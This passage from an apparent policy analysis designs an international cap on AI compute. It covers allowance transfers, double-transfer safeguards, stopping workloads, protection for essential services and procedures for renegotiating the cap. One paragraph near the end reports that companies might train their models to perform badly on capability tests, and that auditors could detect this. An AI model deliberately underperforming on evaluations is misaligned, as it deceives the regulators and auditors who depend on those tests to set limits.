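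In the safe order, D must not take the hours back just because it has heard nothing for a week. Zhu and Wang explain that B may never have received the message, or may have received it, raised its limit and sent a confirmation that was lost. D cannot tell these cases apart however long it waits, and in the second case taking the hours back would bring the combined limits to 2,050 million. D can safely cancel only if B confirms that it has not accepted the transfer and will reject it if the message arrives later. Zhu and Wang give each transfer a record that can change only once, from pending to either accepted or cancelled. Without such a confirmation from B, the hours stay out of use until the quarter ends, which would be a one-time loss of 2.5% of the cap.

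B and D are in different states, so the states' shares must also change. X's share rises from 1,400 to 1,450 million, and Y's falls from 600 to 550 million. Under the same rule, D lowers its limit first, then Y lowers its share, X raises its share, and B raises its limit.

Transfers also need an adjustment if each operator's safety margin depends on the accuracy of its own meters. Suppose true use could exceed the reading by 1% at D and by 5% at B. Then 50 million recorded hours could mean up to 50.5 million actual hours at D, but 52.5 million at B. If D lowers its limit by 50 million recorded hours, B should raise its own by only about 48 million to keep the same guarantee.

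### Limiting a rate instead of a total

Escrow never lets the total exceed the limit, but it leaves some hours unused. Internet companies often prefer to risk exceeding the limit so that less goes unused. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, consider a provider with ten hosting centres that wants to limit one service to 100 megabits per second in total. If every centre enforces a limit of 100, the service could reach 1,000, but if every centre enforces 10, a service whose users all connect to one centre gets only a tenth of its entitlement.

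One solution is for each centre to measure its own traffic and regularly send the figure to a few others chosen at random, so that every centre can estimate total demand. In the simpler of two methods, a centre that estimates total demand at 125 against a limit of 100 discards a fifth of its traffic. The other method divides the limit according to how many connections each centre is serving, and it still worked with 490 limiters. In a test on ten servers across North America, researchers moved all the demand to four of them. Giving each server a fixed tenth of the limit wasted the share of the six idle servers, while sharing the limit let the four busy servers use all of it, though they occasionally exceeded it. Some error is unavoidable because centres learn about changes in demand after a delay.

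This would suit a cap on the rate of computation. Suppose the treaty allowed at most 926,000 H100-equivalents to run at any moment, or about 2 billion H100-hours a quarter. If the operators ran 5% over the cap for a minute before their estimates reflected the excess, they would do fewer than 800 extra H100-hours of work.

Relying on estimates works less well for a cap on the quarter's total, because computation can't be undone. A bad estimate early in the quarter would do little harm, since the sites could slow down later. But if operators relied on estimates to the end and those estimates were 2% too low, they would finish 40 million hours over the cap, too late to correct it. For this kind of cap, operators would do better to use estimates to decide whom to ask for spare hours, and escrow to determine who may run.

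Rate limiting also fails less safely when sites lose contact. If each of $N$ sites runs as if the others were idle, together they can reach $N$ times the limit. The four operators own too few chips for that, but they could still exceed the limit by 35%. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that each disconnected site fall back to $1/N$ of the limit. Under the rate cap, operator A could then run only about 231,000 of its 500,000 chips, so falling back on the agreed allocations would make more sense.

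### Giving the same allowance twice

The database protocols assume that computers may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. A dishonest D could lower its limit by 50 million hours once, then send notice of the transfer to both B and C. Both would raise their limits in good faith, and the limits would add up to 2,050 million hours. Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias (2025) point out in *Stingray* that earlier bounded counters fail when a participant is malicious.

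Digital signatures solve part of the problem. If D has to sign and number every transfer, nobody can forge one in its name, and D cannot later deny making it. But D can still sign two transfers with the same number, one to B and one to C. When B and C compare records, they will have proof that D cheated, although by then they may have used the hours.

To prevent an operator from transferring the same hours twice, the treaty could require witnesses to countersign each transfer before the receiver raises its limit. An honest witness signs only one transfer with a given number. Suppose the four operators act as witnesses and each transfer needs three signatures. To give the same hours to B and C, D would need six signatures. D can sign both transfers, but the other three operators will sign only one each, which makes five. If A is also dishonest, A and D can both sign twice, and the fraud succeeds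 if B signs one transfer and C signs the other.

A group of $3f+1$ witnesses can tolerate $f$ dishonest ones if each transfer needs $2f+1$ signatures. For example, seven witnesses could tolerate two dishonest ones if each transfer needed five signatures. The extra witnesses could be inspectors from several states, but the scheme works only if fewer than a third of all the witnesses are dishonest. If two rival blocs each supplied half the witnesses, the scheme would fail if one bloc cheated together.

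Conflicting transfers can also deadlock if some witnesses sign one and some sign the other, leaving neither with enough signatures. In Sui, a blockchain that uses this kind of voting, such a conflict can lock the account for up to 24 hours. Sridhar and colleagues designed a faster way to unlock the account, and a counter that lets an owner make many payments at once. A compute cap probably needs neither, because an operator that makes a few transfers a week can make them one at a time, and a day's delay is tolerable in a 90-day quarter.

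Tamper-resistant hardware is another defence against transferring the same hours twice. The sealed guarantee processors proposed for AI chips could include a counter that only goes up. To make a transfer, D's device would lower D's limit, advance the counter and sign the notice in one operation, so it could never issue the same number twice. B could then accept the notice without waiting for witnesses. However, anyone who broke into the device could give the same hours to every other operator, and a nation-state could probably break in. A treaty between rivals should therefore use witnesses even if the operators also have this hardware.

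### Why the operators do not need one common ledger

Bitcoin and many later systems prevent double spending by having all participants agree on a single order for all transfers. This kind of agreement, called consensus, is slow and hard to implement correctly. Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* that consensus is unnecessary if each account has only one owner. The owner decides the order of its own outgoing transfers, and the others only have to check that the account held enough to cover them. Incoming transfers can arrive in any order, because a missing one just makes the balance look smaller than it is.

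In this design, the owner signs and numbers each transfer and lists the incoming transfers on which it depends. Suppose B receives D's 50 million hours and, before using any of its allowance, gives 620 million to A. B's notice would list D's transfer, and the other operators would not accept B's transfer until they had also seen D's. In trials with up to 100 participants, the system handled 1.5 to 6 times as many transfers as one based on consensus.

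The result does not hold for shared accounts. If $k$ owners can draw on the same account, they need consensus among themselves, though nobody else has to take part. This would affect the 100-million-hour reserve for newcomers and emergencies if X and Y held it jointly. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) narrows this requirement to cases where simultaneous withdrawals would overdraw the account. X and Y could withdraw 30 and 40 million hours at the same time without consensus, but if they wanted 60 and 70 million, they would have to agree on who came first. Giving each state half of the reserve avoids the problem, but one half could run out while the other goes unused.

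Guerraoui and colleagues still assume that nobody can break the cryptography and that participants can broadcast securely, so all the honest ones see the same transfers from each sender. Standard broadcast methods need more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest, much like the witness scheme. An owner that breaks the rules may become unable to make any transfers, which seems acceptable under a cap.

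An operator that transfers unused allowance to another can still use the same hours itself, even if the transfer is validly signed. Using allowance means running chips in the operator's own building, so it doesn't appear in the transfer records the way spending a coin does. Only the operator's meters and licences could prevent or reveal this double use, so a compute cap relies on them working, an assumption that a currency does not need.

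### When communication fails

No transfer protocol can move allowance between operators that cannot communicate. Zhu and Wang prove a version of this for agents' budgets. Suppose one hour of allowance is left, still unassigned, when two sites lose contact. Neither can tell whether the other has used it. If both may use it, the total can exceed the cap, so at most one site can have the right to it, and that site must be chosen before the connection fails.

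If the link between X and Y failed on day 80, before D's transfer, all four operators could keep using their own allowances, but B would have to stop at 600 million hours and D's spare 50 million would stay with D. A political break would have the same effect, because the protocol lets D refuse any request. The operators could reduce the loss by exchanging spare hours every week instead of waiting until someone runs short, but they would then have to guess their needs earlier.

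If an operator went silent, its unused allowance would have to stay with it until inspectors had read its final meter and confirmed that its site had shut down, even if another operator was stopping work for lack of hours. Balegas and colleagues note that if a data centre fails permanently, the others can recover its rights from their records. Under a cap, though, a silent operator's chips may still be running. If D's last report showed 120 million hours and its chips had since reached 180 million, the others might share out 80 million hours when only 20 million were left.

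## Handling work that cannot be paused

If no other operator can spare any hours, B has to stop its chips when it reaches 600 million hours, whatever they are doing. Most work can be stopped with little harm, but a hospital or a power grid may depend on some of it. The rules therefore have to distinguish work that can be stopped from work that cannot, and operators will have a reason to claim that ordinary work cannot be stopped.

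The table sorts workloads by what is lost when they stop. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run that can be used to resume the run later.

| Workload | What a stop costs | Time to stop | Use while stopping, per 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with checkpoints | Work since the last save | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 17,000 hours |
| Long jobs without checkpoints | All the work so far | Until the job ends, say 48 hours | 4.8 million hours |
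| Ordinary customer service | Income and goodwill | About a minute | 1,700 hours |
| Essential services | Possibly lives | No limit, unless there is a substitute | 2.4 million hours a day |

*The stopping times are round figures for illustration.*

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving a checkpoint every 5–10 minutes when training on 512 chips, and estimates that saving a model with 70 billion parameters takes 30 seconds. Servers that only generate text have nothing to save, and a failed one restarts in under a minute. Essential services can run on the same kind of server, so they are as easy to switch off as other services, but doing so harms the people who depend on them. Only long jobs without checkpoints are technically hard to stop.

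### Technical inability and commercial reluctance

Large training runs already stop often because hardware fails. Meta's Llama 3 training run used about 16,000 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

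Newer systems recover better from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give 95–97% for a Meta job on about 32,000. At 100,000 chips they expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting everything takes 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% for training. They divide the run into copies that train side by side, so only the copy with the failed chip restarts. This shortens the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%.

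An operator therefore can't plausibly claim that a big training run can't stop. At Llama 3's failure rate, a 48-hour run on 16,000 chips without checkpoints would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing. But a job on eight chips would have less than a 1% chance of failing in that time, so its engineers might reasonably skip checkpoints. If B says that 200,000 of its chips need 48 hours to stop, the believable explanation is that they are running something like 25,000 eight-chip jobs.

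Even then, B could probably have added checkpoints. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost a lot of progress to restarts while training one model. For the next model, the team saved more often and added a way to end a job while keeping its results up to that moment. It lost much less progress as a result.

Inspectors can test a claim that a job technically cannot be paused in two simple ways. They can read the job's failure logs to see whether it has already survived interruptions. They can also hold a drill in which they pick a sample of jobs at random, order them to stop without warning, time the stop and check that the jobs resume. If the drill stopped 1% of B's chips for an hour, B would lose 3,750 chip-hours of work, a trivial amount.

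A better test of commercial reluctance is what the operator agrees to when someone offers it something in return. Data centres have long promised "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which permits about 1.3 minutes of downtime a quarter. OpenAI's head of energy policy recalled another large company defending that standard about a year earlier, and doubted that anyone still does (Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Electricity had become scarce, whereas the machines had not changed enough in a year to explain the shift. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, describes operators offering to cut their electricity use in exchange for a faster grid connection.

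OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia will need about 3,200 megawatts, and a 25-year agreement lets Georgia Power cut up to 1,000 of them when demand is high (Georgia Power 2026). An operator with a contract like that would struggle to convince treaty inspectors that none of its work could be paused. But the contract is only suggestive evidence that the work can be paused. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that a grid operator need not care whether a cut comes from the computing work or from on-site batteries and generators. Inspectors would have to check that the chips themselves slowed down.

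### Field tests of cutting power on request

Several field tests have checked this. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes one at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, where software controlled a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s. On two days in May 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours at peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

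The researchers labelled each job by how much slowdown its users would accept: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then slowed chips, paused jobs or moved jobs onto fewer chips. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. Real-time services were labelled "none", so the software did not touch them and the whole cut came from the other jobs.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, faster and longer test in London. A cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips ran for five days and met more than 200 power targets. In one surprise emergency, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other cuts of 10–40% lasted between two and ten hours. During these, the most important jobs kept nearly their full speed while less important ones waited. The test covered training, fine-tuning and batch inference, but no live services.

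Williams and colleagues also tested inference, using simulated requests to two clusters of 80 H100s, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. When they limited the power in Virginia for three hours, about 10% of its traffic moved to Illinois. Answers from Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later, which users would hardly notice. This helps Virginia's power grid but doesn't help enforce a global cap, because Illinois did the work instead. If C owned both sites, its total compute use would be the same as before. If D owned the Illinois site, D would have to serve C's customers out of its own allocation.

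Companies are starting to do this commercially. Terrell's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (2026) says Google has contracts to cut up to one gigawatt by limiting or shifting machine-learning work. CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions* says most arrangements are still pilots or one-off agreements. It also cites a survey in which data-centre operators said they could cut their peak power by 10–30%. EPRI (2026), an American research institute that coordinates many of the tests, lists nine sites, including one under construction in Virginia that will try the method at commercial scale.

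These results show that software can find and slow the flexible work within a minute. They are weaker evidence for a site that has used up its allocation, which might need a 100% cut for 23 days, and no test has come close to that. Both tests were also small, and staff at Emerald AI, which makes the control software, wrote them up.

### How far use can overshoot

The excess depends on how many chips are running and how long they take to stop. Let $r_i$ be the number of H100-equivalents running at site $i$ when its allocation runs out, and $t_i$ the hours until they stop. If the site starts nothing new, it can use at most $r_i$ hours of allowance in each of those hours. Adding up the sites gives

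$$\text{overshoot} \;\le\; \sum_i r_i\, t_i.$$

If 200,000 of B's chips need 48 hours to stop, the overshoot is 9.6 million chip-hours, or 1.6% of B's allocation. B's other 175,000 chips, which stop within ten minutes, add up to about 29,000 chip-hours. If all 1.25 million chips in the example needed 48 hours, the world total could exceed the cap by 60 million chip-hours, or 3%. If they all stopped within ten minutes, the excess would be about 0.01%.

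B can prevent most of this by winding down earlier. If it knows that winding down will take 9.6 million hours, it can stop starting new jobs once it has used 590.4 million and finish within its allocation. The remaining overshoot comes from events that nobody planned for, such as an inspector finding that B's meter has been reading low, the parties cutting the cap in the middle of a quarter, or hours that B expected from D never arriving.

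Stopping too abruptly can also strain the grid. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips started or stopped together, the data centre's power use changed by tens of megawatts. B could instead ramp down over 15 minutes, as the Phoenix cluster did. For all 375,000 chips, this would use about 47,000 chip-hours, which is well within B's limit.

### Reserving, slowing, borrowing and sharing

The simplest remedy is for the scheduler to reserve all the chip-hours a job will need before it starts. This works well for jobs of predictable length, but big training runs are not very predictable. Suppose B plans a run that needs 100,000 chips for 30 days of useful work, or 72 million chip-hours. The run will use 90 million chip-hours if 80% of its time is useful, but 164 million if only 44% is. If B reserves 90 million and the useful share turns out to be 44%, the reservation will run out when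 the training is 55% done. Reserving 164 million would be safe but might tie up 74 million chip-hours that B could have used or transferred.

For a run with checkpoints, B needs to reserve only enough compute to reach the next checkpoint, which is ten minutes' worth. Reserving compute for the whole run makes sense for jobs that would lose all their progress if stopped, but it fails if such a job continues into the next quarter, because B's allocation for that quarter does not exist yet.

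Slowing work down disrupts it less than stopping it, but it helps only with work that has no fixed end. If C slows a customer service, the service produces fewer answers and the allowance lasts longer. If B runs its 48-hour jobs at half speed, they take 96 hours and do the same amount of arithmetic. They may even use more allowance, since a cap in chip-hours counts an hour on a slow chip the same as an hour on a fast one, and B's overshoot would double to 19.2 million chip-hours. A meter that counts clock cycles would avoid this increase for chips slowed by lowering their clock speed, but the jobs would still use as much allowance as they do at full speed. To save hours under a plain chip-hour count, an operator has to run fewer chips.

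B could also borrow from the next quarter. It would finish its jobs, use 609.6 million hours, and start the next quarter with 590.4 million. The cap would then hold over the two quarters together but not in the first one. Borrowing the same amount every quarter would add nothing further to the excess, since each new loan only replaces the last, but a growing debt would add to it each quarter. A treaty could limit debts to, say, 2% of an allocation. Borrowing would still depend on B being a member next quarter, and an operator that planned to leave would borrow as much as it could.

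The last option is a common reserve, such as the 20 million hours that the parties might hold back for emergencies. B's overrun alone would take nearly half of it. A reserve is best suited to covering one operator's bad luck, and it helps least when everyone runs short together, which is likely near the end of a quarter. Operators that know about the reserve may also plan with less slack.

A sensible treaty would probably combine these measures: full reservation for jobs that cannot save their progress, fewer chips for ordinary services, and small loans or a reserve for surprises. None of them suits an essential service that has to run throughout every quarter. Such a service needs a protected minimum of hours that the operator keeps for essential work, whatever else it has to stop.

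### How protected work concentrates a cut

Suppose C uses 216 of its 400 million hours on essential services, enough to run 100,000 chips without a break. The parties then cut the cap by 20%, and C's allocation falls to 320 million. The essential services still take 216 million, so everything else has to shrink from 184 to 104 million hours, a cut of 43%. In general, if an operator protects a fraction $p$ of its hours and its allocation falls by a fraction $c$, the rest falls by

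$$\frac{c}{1-p}.$$

If 10% of the hours are protected, a 20% cut in total hours removes 22% of the unprotected hours. If 80% are protected, the same cut removes all the unprotected hours, and any deeper cut would reach essential services.

Power companies in Texas met this problem in February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out almost half of the state's generation. They would normally have rotated the blackouts so that no district was dark for long. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, told legislators that the companies could rotate blackouts only to a limited extent, partly because so many circuits served critical users (testimony republished by Desdemona Despair). Districts without critical users bore more of the shortage. *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, from the American energy regulator FERC, recommended improving the ability to rotate blackouts.

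The report also mentions power losses at gas wells and gas-gathering facilities, which the rolling blackouts may have partly caused. Gas fuels many power stations, so cutting power to a gas facility can worsen a power shortage. A list of essential computing could have similar gaps. It might include a hospital's diagnostic model but omit the login service that doctors use to reach it.

### The incentive to call work essential

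Whether an operator gains by calling its work essential depends on how the treaty applies a cut. If every allocation falls by 20%, C loses 80 million hours however much of its work it calls essential, and the label affects only which of its jobs stop first. If protected hours are exempt and the cut of 400 million falls on the remaining 1,784 million, C loses only 41 million hours, and A, B and D each lose 22% instead of 20%. If C also relabelled its other 184 million hours as essential, it would lose nothing and the others would each lose 25%.

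The safer rule is therefore to cut every allocation equally and let operators choose what to protect within their own. This is hard on C, which serves the hospitals. The parties could allow for this once, when they set the allocations, so that C has one chance to exaggerate its needs instead of one at every cut.

European governments differ on which gas users to protect in a shortage. EU law requires countries to keep supplying "protected customers". CEER's *Status Review on Application of the Supply Standard in SoS Regulation* (2024), from Europe's energy regulators, reports that Austria and Finland protect only households, while other countries add small businesses and essential social services. Those additions may not exceed 20% of a country's annual gas consumption. Since 2024, EU countries have also been able to temporarily cut protected customers' non-essential use in exceptional situations,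 according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Both ideas would be useful in a compute cap. A limit on the protected share would keep cuts from falling too heavily on unprotected work, although a 20% limit applied to each operator would cover only 80 million of C's 216 million hours. Protection should apply to uses rather than customers, because a hospital may run an emergency diagnosis system and a marketing chatbot on the same contract. Companies already blur the line between essential services and others. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* says that high reliability is critical for Search and Maps as well as for customers in essential industries like healthcare. A Maps outage would inconvenience many people and might delay some ambulances, so even an honest inspector could struggle to decide whether Maps should be protected.

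An inspector can test a claim that work is essential by asking the user what happens when the service stops. If a hospital can go back to human radiologists for six hours, its scan-reading model needs protection only from longer interruptions. A supervised drill would show whether the substitute works. Deducting 1.1 hours of allocation for each protected hour would also discourage false labels. At that rate, C's essential services would use up an extra 21.6 million hours of its allocation, and relabelling everything else as essential would use up another 18.4 million.

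### Licences that expire and services that must continue

A chip that halts when its licence runs out stops whatever it is running. The mechanism is meant to do this, but it is dangerous for a hospital that relies on the chip. Petrie and Aarne's design requirements for such hardware say that false alarms should be rare, so that honest work is not disrupted. Meeting that requirement would not fully protect essential services, because even a correct stop can be disastrous for them.

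Licences that last for days protect a service against a failed delivery, as long as the operator renews them early. C could renew seven-day licences every day, and Petrie suggests satellite links as a backup. Expiry times should also be staggered, because if all 100,000 of C's essential chips expired in the same hour, one missed delivery would stop the whole service. With expiry times spread over a week, C would lose only about 600 chips an hour. If the signers refused to renew, each chip could still have six days left on its licence, or 14.4 million chip-hours in total.

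Early renewal does not help if C has used its whole allocation, because the signers will then issue nothing. C's 216 million protected hours would have to be held separately, reserved for named chips and released at 2.4 million hours a day, so that C could not use them early for something else.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more radical solution, a "bill of rights" under which a chip without a valid licence falls back to a "baseline ruleset" instead of halting. They say this ruleset could always permit two kinds of computation. The first is anything that runs on a small cluster, provided the chips can confirm that the cluster's outside connections are too slow for it to be part of a larger one. The second is specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as answering questions with a particular model and particular safeguards, or running a common scientific simulation. Most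 chips used for inference might then never need a licence.

The baseline was not designed for a cap on total computation and fits one badly, because it restricts what a chip may do but not how much. If all 1.25 million chips in the example spent the quarter running approved models, they would use 2,700 million chip-hours without a single licence. The safety test also does not check whether a model is essential, so one that writes birthday cards could easily pass.

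Adding a limit in hours would restore the cap, but the limit has to suit the service. A guarantee of 160 hours a quarter for every chip would give C's 250,000 chips 40 million hours, enough to keep about 18,500 of them running around the clock in rotation, but C's essential services need 100,000. Guaranteeing all 2,160 hours in the quarter on 100,000 named chips and none on the others would be better, although someone would then have to verify which chips the hospitals were using.

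Who signs the list of approved workloads matters as much as its contents. Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules, and that permanently approving a model is risky because its dangers may become clear only long after its release. Both problems are worse for essential services, because the states that depend on a model will be the least willing to let its approval end. Requiring several states to sign, and having each approval expire after a few years with plenty of notice, would reduce the risk. However, a hospital could eventually need a foreign government's permission to keep its system running.

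## Renegotiating the cap and the shares

Allocations that suit the four operators this quarter may be badly wrong within a year. Operators buy chips at different rates, newcomers arrive, researchers find ways to get more out of each chip, and governments change their minds about how dangerous AI is. The parties therefore need a way to change the cap and the shares, and they need to know in advance what happens if they cannot agree.

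### Why allocations go out of date

Satariano and colleagues cite Epoch AI's forecast that the number of AI chips in the world will double about every nine months. At that rate, the four operators' capacity would grow from 2,700 to 5,400 million hours in three quarters. A cap of 2,000 million hours would fall from 74% of capacity to 37%, enough to run all their chips for only 33 days of the quarter. If all four broke the cap together, they could exceed it by 3,400 million hours, up from 700 million, by using their idle capacity. A cap would probably slow this growth, because few operators would buy chips they could not run, but operators would still replace old chips with more efficient ones.

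Growth is also uneven. Chinese companies owned about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing abroad. Their stock grew nearly fivefold, but a stock that doubled every nine months would have grown more than sixfold. If the world total had grown at that rate, a share based on China's capacity in early 2024 would have been too large two years later.

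Newcomers use up the hours that the parties have set aside for them. A reserve of 100 million hours has room for only one newcomer with 50,000 chips, and a second of the same size would need hours that existing operators already hold.

Changed views of risk could raise or lower the cap. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would test newly trained models and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions if, among other things, researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

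### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed cap limits computation, but people keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the training computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, 2,000 million hours will achieve next year what takes 6,000 million today, and in two years what takes 18,000 million today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An operator could therefore stay within its allocation and still build increasingly capable systems.

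One response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. To cancel a threefold yearly gain, the parties would have to cut the cap by 24% every quarter, from 2,000 million hours to 667 million after a year. With a constant share, operator C would have only 175 million hours after three cuts, less than the 216 million its essential services use. Better algorithms might reduce what those services need too, but the threefold figure is for training, so the parties can't count on a similar gain for services. To give the same protection, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would also have to fall to about five after a year, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed the limit.

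Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. Each state would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to find.

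When the AI Futures Project presented Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the US and China, one reader argued that it should go further and punish researchers who spread new methods. A co-author of the plan replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, a compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress, which would considerably weaken the objection that better algorithms would undermine the cap. But the figure is one person's estimate in an online discussion.

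The remaining reply is to adjust the limits by measured capability. In its proposals for pacing American companies, the AI Futures Project suggests that the government test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and combine the results in a single index. The government would then use the index to adjust the share of compute that companies may spend on improving their models. With a constant share, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. The same criticism applies to a constant cap.

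Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by using automated reviewers to search the companies' work for signs of it. Rival states would find the tests harder to arrange, because each would have to let outsiders examine its best models, which is far more intrusive than counting chip-hours. The tests also happen after training, so a cut based on their results cannot prevent the jump in capability that triggered it.

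Scheduled cuts are the easiest to enforce because they need no new measurements, but they cannot keep up with a threefold yearly gain for long. A slower schedule with restrictions on the most dangerous research looks more durable, if states will accept them.

### The dispute over Plan A

An argument in July 2026 concerned whether states need a formal procedure for such decisions. Plan A would make AI research public and let the United States and China each disable the other's AI chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China.

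*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it details how to make compute visible and how to destroy it but has almost nothing on how governments would decide which uses to allow. In one episode from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

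The critic says that agreements normally exist to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes does. A government about to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know what happens before anyone flips the switch, and the critic asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The scenario shows the governments making wise decisions, but nothing in a contest of bargaining power makes that likely. The critic doesn't think the missing procedure is an oversight, since one that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

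One of the plan's authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. The team will gladly adopt any specific arrangement that works better than power politics, and it may try to design one later. Even without one, the author argues, public research and the mutual threat to compute would significantly improve on the present, although governments would have to improvise case by case. On whether China would want a deal, the author says that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one, so the United States would become keener if China caught up.

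The critic replied that the loose structure is an obstacle to adoption. The risk from AI is diffuse and uncertain, while the power to cripple a rival's economy would be concrete, and a government could use it for reasons unrelated to that risk. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' compute. An unstable president might do the same on a whim. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

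A loose deal would probably be better than none if both governments signed it, but that does not answer the critic's point that the looseness may stop them from signing. A compute cap is easier to renegotiate, because the parties have to settle one total and a list of shares instead of judging each new training method. They can also write down in advance what limit applies if they fail to agree, so both governments will know the limit even while their leaders are arguing.

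### Five ways to change the cap

| Procedure | What changes the cap | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Figures already in the treaty | The schedule continues |
| Automatic formula | A measurement, such as a capability index | The formula continues, unless the parties dispute the measurement |
| Periodic bargaining | A new deal at each review | The old cap stays, tightens or lapses, depending on the treaty |
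| Quorum vote | A large enough majority | The proposal fails and the old cap stays |
| Emergency change | One official or a few states, for a short time | The change expires and the old cap returns |

A **fixed schedule** is the most predictable procedure and responds least to news. *Plan A by AI 2040* contains a loosening schedule that lets production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Cuts can follow a schedule just as easily.

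**Automatic formula.** The parties could divide the cap each quarter by the measured improvement in algorithms. A 10% improvement would reduce a cap of 2,000 million hours to about 1,818 million. A state that wants a high cap will then find reasons to dispute any large measured improvement. The treaty should therefore name a fallback figure, such as the average of the last four measurements, so that a dispute doesn't freeze the cap.

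**Periodic bargaining.** Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but say the interval may have to be shorter. In three years, capacity could grow 16-fold and the computation needed for a given capability could fall 27-fold. Between conferences, the United States and China could revise the treaty whenever both agreed. Without agreement, the treaty would stay as it was. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it would also keep in place a limit that is too loose.

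**Quorum vote.** The result depends on how the parties weight the votes. State X (home of A and B) has 70% if votes follow allocations, and state Y (home of C and D) has 75% if they follow population, so either weighting lets one state pass anything that needs a two-thirds majority. Requiring a majority on both sides gives each a veto, which supports the critic's doubt that the two powers could find a procedure they both accept. Voting would be more useful in a treaty with dozens of members that do not fall into two blocs.

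Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Without a central body, each state could lower its own share at once and ask the others to match the cut. Emergency powers should probably allow only cuts, because withholding an hour of computation by mistake does far less harm than allowing one by mistake, which nobody can undo.

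### What happens when nobody agrees

A state will accept a new cap only if it prefers that cap to what would happen without an agreement, so that default determines who has to make concessions. Suppose state X wants to keep the cap at 2,000 million hours and state Y wants to cut it to 1,600 million.

| Default | Most the operators could use in the first quarter without agreement (millions of hours) | In the fourth | Who can afford to wait |
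|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cap | 2,000 | 2,000 | X |
| Tighten by 10% a quarter | 1,800 | 1,312 | Y |
| Lapse | 2,700 | 5,400 | Whoever can expand fastest |

*The last row assumes that capacity doubles in nine months.*

If the old cap stays, X can refuse every proposal, so Y has to offer something in return for a cut. If the cap tightens automatically, it reaches 1,620 million after two quarters without Y doing anything, so X has to make the offer. If the cap lapses, X's operators can add 490 million hours a quarter by running their idle chips, while Y's can add only 210 million. X could threaten to do this even if it would rather keep some limit.

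Lapsing is the most dangerous default, because operators can build up idle chips while the cap is in force and switch them on as soon as it ends. Forethought warns that the compute accumulated under Plan A, which it calls "dry tinder", could make the race after a collapse faster than if there had never been a deal. A faster race matters much less if disaster was 99% likely without a deal than if it was 10% likely, because the risk has little room to rise.

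Keeping the old cap is safer in the short run, though better algorithms gradually undermine it. The best default is probably a slow automatic cut that stops at a floor high enough for essential services. The cut cannot be too steep, because a state that expects to want more compute may refuse to sign such a treaty or leave it later.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

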